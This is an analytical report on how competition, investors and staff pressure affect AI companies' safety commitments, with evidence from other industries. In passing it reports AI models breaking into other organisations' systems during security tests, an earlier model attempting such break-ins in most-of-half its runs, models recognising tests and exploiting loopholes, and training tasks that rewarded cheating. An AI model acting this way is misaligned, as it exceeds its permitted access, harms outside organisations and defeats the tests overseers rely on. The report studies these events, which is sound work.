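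The petition gives another indication. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi, Mowshowitz's newsletter, relays a count by Andrew Trask that divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

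Worried researchers moving to Anthropic could explain this pattern. Such moves would make Anthropic more cautious and its rivals less so, without changing the industry's average. However, Anthropic's staff may have been encouraged to sign because its chief executive and several co-founders did.

### What staff have won by acting together

Researchers who are hard to replace have the most power when they threaten to leave together. In November 2023, more than 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit to get Sam Altman reinstated as CEO. No comparable share of an AI developer's staff has threatened to leave unless the company took more care.

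In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. A few resigned, and Google let the contract expire. The employees changed what their own company did, but Palantir and other contractors carried on with the project.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 is a clearer example of replacement, though it involved two companies rather than two researchers. More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Pentagon cut off Anthropic anyway, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026)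 reports that critics thought the deal's terms left broad room for surveillance.

The July 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", had far more support but asked for less, since it did not yet call on anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). No signatory promised to stop work if the government did nothing.

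The signatories also agreed on little beyond the request. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing development might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Schulman wanted companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes both and names two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, that helped organise the petition.

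Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. It is therefore weak evidence that staff forced their employers to do anything. Some staff were still nervous about signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied the list on its first day, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous. Meta employees also signed, although Mark Zuckerberg took the opposite side. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) describes an article in which he argued against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions and said he was surprised by how much "doom" he was hearing.

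Worried staff may have had more influence in August, when OpenAI paused some of its model development. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. He may be right, since the company had just lost several safety leaders and was competing with Anthropic for staff. But Freedman does not work at OpenAI, and the company already had reason enough to pause because its models had just broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

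By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought that their companies' strongest unreleased models might never be safe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debate, who said the models had been hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the danger was, and people who knew the models feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

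OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work. Neither company said that staff objections were the reason. The interviews suggest that although some worried staff have left, many remain at the companies, including some who are willing to talk to reporters.

### Legal protection for staff who speak out

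California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, protects some people who report dangers at AI companies. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on the investigation.

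SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of serious safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify. Other California law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. SB 53 also does not cover talking to a newspaper, so it would not directly protect the people who spoke to Mills.

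The law's protections matter more if developers keep their strongest models to themselves, an option that both Anthropic and OpenAI have debated. Customers and independent researchers can discover faults in a model they use. If only employees can use it, they may be the only people able to warn anyone. The law can protect the jobs of employees who give a warning, but it does not require the developer to stop the work they complain about.

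### When AI systems can do the work

A developer may soon need fewer people willing to do a risky task. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In August Anthropic said that it made heavy internal use of two advanced models for coding, generating data and longer autonomous tasks. It had no plans to release one of them, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern".

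These systems make a refusal less effective even if they cannot replace a whole team. In the earlier example of 20 qualified people, the chance of staffing a risky task that needs three of them was 32%. If AI does enough of the work that the task needs only one person, the chance rises to 88%, even though nobody has become less cautious.

AI has replaced people less than its share of code suggests, because people still choose what to build, decide how to use scarce chips and judge whether the results make sense. For a while, the people who remain may become more important. Suppose five engineers each check 20 changes to a company's software every week. If AI raises the total from 100 changes to 500, each engineer has to check 100, and one who refuses holds up five times as much work as before. Engineers keep this power only as long as the company requires people to check the changes.

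A developer cannot retrain a researcher who refuses a dangerous task, and the researcher can also resign and tell a regulator why. An AI system might refuse too, since developers train their models to turn down some requests, but the developer can retrain it or use a version without that training. For example, OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to refuse for the security test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

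## The record of safety practice at AI companies under competition

Testing times, published policies and delayed models are more direct evidence of how carefully an AI company works than who leaves it. Since 2025, developers have shortened tests and withdrawn promises to pause, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their training for weeks after their models behaved dangerously.

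### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to check its new o3 model for danger. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

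OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That is plausible for routine tests, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but less convincing for tests that need outside experts.

The testers also had more specific complaints. OpenAI had promised to *fine-tune* models (train copies further on specialist material) to find out how much they could help someone make a biological weapon, but the Financial Times found that it had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee criticised OpenAI for testing unfinished versions of models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI did not contradict either complaint when it replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that the versions it tested were nearly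 identical to the final ones.

OpenAI cut its testing time while testing was becoming harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

People involved said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. But SoftBank's deal with the company was only weeks old, so the timing alone can't show whether rivals or investors contributed more to the hurry.

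### Clauses that depend on rivals

When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the shorter tests, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under it, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

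OpenAI reasons that a strict filter achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 50%. The last condition would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they stop only 51%. If every attacker would use the rival's model anyway, this change hardly affects the danger. If some would use only OpenAI's model because they know it better, more of them will succeed, and OpenAI itself decides whether the increase is meaningful.

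Two developers with this clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each has to stay more careful than the other. But one careless developer could lower the standard for the rest.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

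Anthropic withdrew that promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

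In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove a high risk either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Anthropic added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one developer might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

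Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in some situations. These promises apply to models that could fit two years of AI progress into one year, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model and clear evidence that no rival soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
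| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Rivals are close behind and careless | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation in which the old pledge would have hurt Anthropic the most. In race models, this situation is also the most dangerous.

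The new policy requires Anthropic to disclose more. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report if it leaves out important details about the most capable models. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a serious risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Outsiders should learn more about the risks as a result, but Anthropic's commitment to stop development is now weaker.

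Critics disagree about how serious the change was. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that its employees had never described this pledge as depending on what rivals did. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet faced the situation in which it would pause while others continued. If so, it was not yet obliged to pause when it gave up the pledge.

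### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, some of them citing their competitors.

The institute's staff gathered evidence from public documents and a company survey up to June 3. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They could weigh 37 indicators as they liked. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, where 4.0 is an A. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives scores from a year earlier for seven of the companies.

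| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F |

Six of the seven companies improved their scores over the year, which does not suggest a simple decline. Compared with the late 2025 edition, however, four of eight companies scored lower and only Meta improved. Since then the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer, so small changes in score mean little. Companies have also written more policies. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Anthropic notes that California, New York and the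 European Union have begun to require such documents. A developer can score higher for a fuller policy even if it removes the one commitment that would have required it to stop.

The index depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The institute admits that it often cannot tell a secretive company from a careless one and has to assume that official reports are true. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, which may have contributed to its fall in the index. The grades do not cover the pauses of August 2026, because the institute had stopped collecting evidence by then.

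Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers who publish their models for customers to adapt with their own safety controls. Reviewers who share the institute's concerns may grade harshly, but they probably do so for every company, so the ranking is more informative than the number of Fs.

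### Pauses and delays in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI then paused *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

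OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws with little human help. OpenAI strengthened the barriers around its training systems and monitored its models more closely. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it checked.

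The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release slipped by some weeks. In a later test without its usual safeguards, Astra never tried to break into the systems around it, while an earlier model tried in 56% of runs. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for the improvement, so it is unclear how much the pause contributed.

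Axios reports that, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that most of this training had resumed, but some remained on hold until staff reviewed it or monitoring improved.

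Anthropic had also slowed some work before the break-ins became public. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, because it was producing new ones faster than staff could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that rewarded models for cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic did this weeks before it raised $65 billion, when it had a strong reason to show investors rapid progress. But repairing faulty tasks also improves models, so the freeze involved less conflict between safety and profit than it might seem.

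The prospectus revealed that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. But shareholders have a financial reason to want this protection, because the models are the company's most valuable property. A month's delay to address a danger that threatened only outsiders would be stronger evidence that Anthropic will give up profit for safety.

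Both companies kept working on products throughout. On the day OpenAI announced strict limits on Astra's hacking abilities, Anthropic released updated models that interrupted users less often. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that questions about medicine or biology would trigger 85% fewer safety interventions. Customers had complained that the previous versions refused too many legitimate requests. Better filters could remove false alarms without letting more dangerous requests through, but the percentage alone does not show whether this happened.

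Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* accused developers of claiming to support a slowdown while continuing to train and release models. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify.

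### How to tell the causes apart

A developer might relax or tighten its safety practice because of investors, rivals, its founders' ambitions, government pressure or a sincere change of mind about risk. Each of these causes would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Investor pressure | Investors asked for the change, or their money depended on it | Developers that don't need outside money did the same |
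| Rivalry | The new policy depends on what rivals do | The developer would not go back if its rivals slowed down |
| Founders' ambition | Founders pressed ahead with plenty of money and no close rival | Founders gave up projects they wanted |
| Government pressure | Officials asked for the change or threatened the company | The company was defying officials on what they had asked for |
| Changed view of risk | New findings came first, and the company acted on them at a cost | Its own estimate of the danger moved the other way |

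These causes can work together. For example, investors' money lets rivals grow faster, and founders who want to win watch rivals more closely. A company's explanation is weak evidence by itself, because executives would rather blame competition than admit to pleasing investors.

Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on private investors, weakened their promises to pause. Google DeepMind and Meta did the same with advertising profits behind them, so dependence on private investors cannot fully explain the change. Rivalry could, since it affects all four companies, but so could imitation or the turn against regulation in Washington.

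### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Rivalry is the best-supported explanation for Anthropic's loosening of its safety commitments. The company cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The promises Anthropic retained are better evidence than these statements. It still promised a delay when it was ahead or when its rivals were being careful, which a company that simply wanted to go faster would have no reason to do.

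Founders' ambition could have produced nearly the same policy, since founders who believe that AI will turn out better if Anthropic leads would also refuse to stop while rivals continued. To separate ambition from rivalry, one would have to see whether Anthropic, with a clear lead, delayed a model as promised or found a reason not to. Rivalry would better explain the policy in the first case, and ambition in the second.

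The lack of a common rule probably contributed to the change. Direct government pressure is unlikely to explain it, since Anthropic was defying the Pentagon over military use that same month.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models pursuing the wrong goals from "very low" to "low", Axios reports, so it had not come to think that AI was safer. It had changed its mind about whether its tests could settle the question and whether stopping alone would help. Both views may be sincere, but they also suited its business.

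The case for investor pressure is the hardest to judge. According to Coinlive, RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks that when developers change their wording on safety, they signal to investors and policymakers that they will not let safety hold them back in economic competition. Anthropic had raised money shortly before it dropped the pledge, which fits his reading but also means the company was not short of cash at the time. No public document shows an investor asking for the change, and competition with rivals could explain it without pressure from investors. Only internal drafts, board minutes or messages from investors could show whether investors played a part.

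### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI paused even though investors and rivals gave it reasons to continue. Its sales growth had slowed, it was planning to go public, and its closest competitor said it had no need to slow down. A company under these pressures can therefore still pause for a few weeks, at least after a public accident.

New evidence of danger prompted the decision. Forlini reports that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but a spokesperson later told Fortune that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". The company's safety framework also required extra safeguards during development for any model with abilities as dangerous as Astra's. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it built such a model, but it was still planning the update on August 18, eleven days after concluding that Astra might be such a model.

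It is less clear why OpenAI's executives responded to the evidence. They may have feared the harm itself. Heath (2026) reports in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that Sam Altman said the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment" while the large run was on hold. Researchers inside OpenAI worried that the problem was older and more widespread than they had thought, according to Dan Shipper, a technology executive quoted by Axios. The executives may also have wanted to keep those researchers from leaving.

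Investors also had reason to fear government intervention. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Another break-in could have led officials to block Astra. Investors might have preferred a short pause to a block, so the pause does not prove that OpenAI acted against their wishes.

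A pause would be better evidence of what executives want if it followed no accident and neither staff nor officials had called for it. Anthropic's April freeze comes closest, but it also improved the company's training. A longer pause would also be a harder test. Heath thought the stock market would probably have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a public company when it slowed down. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so if it delays a major model again, its executives will see investors' reaction within hours, before they decide how long to wait.

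## Measured effects of financial pressure on safety in other industries

Companies in other industries have been publicly traded for decades, so economists can compare their finances with their accident records. Most of these studies find that financial pressure makes safety worse, typically by 5% to 15%. Others find that profit-seeking owners made workplaces safer, or at least no more dangerous.

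### Earnings forecasts and debt

Investors can punish a listed company whose profits fall even slightly short of stock analysts' forecasts. eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent. A company that only just meets its forecast has often strained to do so. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) therefore compares injuries at such companies with injuries at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. The sample has 35,350 yearly records from workplaces at 868 firms, according to an article that MEC&F Expert Engineers (2017) reposted.

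Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that just met or barely beat their forecasts (about one worker in 24, compared with one in 27 elsewhere), according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. Injuries at these companies were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts to optional spending, which includes training and supervision.

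Caskey and Ozel could not observe the pressure itself, but their results count against one other explanation, that a rush of orders tired workers and also happened to lift profits just above the forecast. A rush of orders should lift some companies far above their forecasts too, and those companies had fewer injuries than the ones that narrowly beat theirs.

Attention from analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors when more analysts took part. AI developers will get this benefit only if analysts ask them about catastrophic risks, and Naveen Sarma of S&P suggested that analysts may not.

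Debt has a similar effect to a demanding forecast. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used the US government's annual injury survey and found that injury rates rose with a company's debt relative to its size. Badly run companies might have both more debt and more accidents, so the researchers also looked at sudden changes in cash flow. Injuries rose when it dropped and fell when it improved.

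Companies with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so shareholders seem to lose from neglected safety too. Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that companies short of cash often pay their debts at the expense of things that are harder to value or bring benefits only in the long run. Anthropic has plenty of cash, but its $441 billion of fixed commitments would act much like debt if its revenue fell.

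Lenders can add to the pressure. They protect themselves by attaching conditions to loans, as Jensen and Meckling described, and gain more say over how a company is run when it breaks those conditions. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety for ordinary employees then gets worse, and attributed this to the cost-cutting that lenders press for.

### Private equity owners

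A private equity firm buys whole companies, usually with borrowed money, and hopes to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues used data from 2000 to 2017 to study what happened when such firms bought American nursing homes. Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021) explains that the researchers could separate the effect of private equity from that of the profit motive in general because most nursing homes were already run for profit.

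A study of nursing homes found that private equity ownership raised patient deaths by 11%. If 100 of every 1,000 patients would have died anyway, about 11 more would die. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined. Comparing raw death rates would have hidden the harm because private equity homes took in healthier patients. The study instead used patients' tendency to choose a nearby home, which means a patient's address partly determines who owns the home they enter.

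The 11% estimate applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on distance. It would be too high if people living near private equity homes were sicker in ways their medical records do not show. Constantine Yannelis, one of the researchers, had expected private equity to do better because it is often good at improving businesses. He told Quartz (*Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*) that homes have little incentive to give better care or even keep patients alive, particularly when their owners focus on the short term.

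Factory and office workers fared better under the same kind of owner. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injuries after private equity firms bought listed companies. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11% to 15%. According to ILPA (2017), an association of investors in private equity funds, the study compared the acquired companies with others of similar size in the same industry.

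Government inspectors also found fewer safety violations under the new owners, which suggests that the fall in reported injuries did not come just from hiding them. Closing the most dangerous sites is also an unlikely explanation, because most of the job cuts came at sites where injuries were already rare. It is harder to rule out that private equity firms choose companies whose safety is easy to improve. The owners apparently gained from the improvement, because companies with larger falls in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market.

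Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw's 2018 draft found no such fall at companies that were already private. It linked the improvement at listed companies to less market pressure for short-term results, which fits the findings on earnings forecasts. On this evidence, Anthropic's safety practice may be under more pressure now that the company is listed than it was under private investors. The founders' votes offer some protection, since other shareholders cannot dismiss the founders for a bad quarter.

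### Airlines, garages and rating agencies

Competition can reduce profits and leave less money for safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, using records from 35 large American carriers between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) from the year before, so that the cost of an accident didn't distort the result.

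When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its accident rate was about 7.4% lower. For an average airline in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was barely statistically significant, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. The result therefore does not simply reflect some airlines having managers who are better at both safety and profit.

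Nearly all the effect came from smaller airlines. The same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents at the smallest carriers in the sample, but Rose found no clear effect at the largest. Accidents are too rare to establish that difference firmly, though reports of near misses and other hazards showed a similar pattern. Rose suggests the difference may arise because regulators watch the largest airlines more closely, or because those airlines find it easier to raise money.

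Rose's study tests the effect of competition on safety only indirectly, because profits also fall for other reasons. She compared airlines within the same year, which would hide the effect of a price war that hurt all of them equally. Her data do not show accidents becoming more likely after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes.

A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, by the management scholar Peter Madsen, suggests that airlines take the most risk when their profits are close to their goal. According to BYU, where Madsen works, the chance of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that profits differed from the goal, whether above or below it. This resembles the pattern of injuries at companies that barely met their forecasts. Rose's method assumed that risk moves steadily in one direction as profits rise, so it could not have detected a peak in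 the middle.

Competition can do more damage when customers want the unsafe product. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a considerably higher share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Cars may have been cleaner in some neighbourhoods with more garages, but the lost customers show that garages had an incentive to be lenient. The extra pollution harmed people who had no part in the test.

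Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings that investors rely on. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Bae, Kang and Wang disputed this in 2015, arguing that Fitch had grown most in industries that earned higher ratings for other reasons, and that the link disappeared once they allowed for this.

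The emissions and ratings studies are relevant to the White House Accord, under which AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who fails a model may lose the client to a more lenient firm.

### Scientists hurrying to publish first

Like AI researchers, structural biologists compete to be first with a discovery, which makes them a closer comparison than airline mechanics. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps other scientists understand diseases and design drugs. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and build a model that fits the resulting pattern. They then deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

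In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive to test whether competition lowers research quality. The archive records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the structure. It also includes quality measures that researchers cannot manipulate, such as how much detail the X-rays captured and how well the model fits data held back for checking. Hill and Stein combined three of these measures into a single score for each of 20,434 newly solved proteins.

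Hill and Stein then estimated how important each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure. They used a statistical model to predict how many citations each structure would attract, based on facts known in advance, such as the species the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

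Two teams were over 60% more likely to be racing for a protein that was important to other scientists than for a less important one, although they raced in only about 10% of the important cases. University and company labs finished the important proteins about two and a half months sooner but did less careful work on them, with quality 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, which suggests that most of the gap doesn't arise because important proteins are harder to solve. The gap shrank by only about a quarter when Hill and Stein compared different projects by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists being drawn to fashionable topics probably doesn't explain most of it either.

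The most convincing comparison is with structural genomics groups, which governments fund to map as many proteins as possible. Scientists in these groups care less about being first, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs. If quality fell for important proteins just because they were harder to map, it should have fallen equally in both kinds of lab. It fell much less in the structural genomics groups, which also spent longer on important proteins instead of hurrying. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations of quality, to competition.

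Labs that turned out to have a rival did not produce noticeably worse structures than labs that did not. Hill and Stein point out that this comparison can miss the effect of competition, because scientists react to the rivals they fear and often do not know whether a rival exists. They therefore compared human proteins with similar proteins from other species, which attract less competition. The extra competition was associated with work that was about two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations worse. That estimate is right only if human proteins differ in no other way that affects quality.

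Hill and Stein also ran an experiment, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that this was unlikely. Those with a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months, about a third less time than the 17 months given by the other group. But their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. Researchers in nine other fields mostly gave similar answers.

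Respondents were describing an imaginary project, and most of the people invited did not reply. Those who did may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that scientists would speed up mostly in ways other than cutting checks. An AI developer in a hurry might likewise work longer hours or drop other projects before cutting its tests.

The penalty for coming second is smaller than this behaviour might suggest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that the losing team receives 21% fewer citations, a split of roughly 56 to 44. In the invented game between two AI companies, a split this close would let both keep testing if each trusted the other to do the same. Structural biologists keep their projects secret, so they have little basis for such trust.

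In the early days of structural biology, a team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and other scientists would usually leave that protein alone. This informal rule removed the need to hurry. It broke down as the field grew and the supply of unsolved proteins shrank.

Other teams later solved the same proteins again and closed about three quarters of the quality gap. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers can also fix a faulty model after release, but someone may use it to do harm before they do.

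### Nuclear plants under new owners

When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power on the open market. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at those that were not. Safety improved after the sales, although many people had expected it to suffer, and the plants also produced more electricity.

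That improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai's *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* re-examined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which could easily have been due to chance when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). Even by Lei and Tsai's figures, the plants did not become measurably less safe under their new owners. These studies provide little evidence about meltdowns, which are far too rare to compare.

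In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman (2014) explains that plant managers in a competitive market gain from avoiding safety incidents. A reactor that is shut down has no electricity to sell, so at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $960,000 in sales every day it is idle. Under the old system, a utility's income depended much less on how well its reactor ran.

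Even a serious accident can cost the owner more than it costs anyone else. Dubin and Rothwell note in *Preparing for the Improbable* that this may have been true of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They contrast it with Chernobyl, which did enormous damage outside the plant.

### Whether the owner pays for the harm

These mixed results suggest that financial pressure damages safety most when harm is hard to see, falls on other people or appears late. Safety seems to suffer less when an accident quickly costs the owner money.

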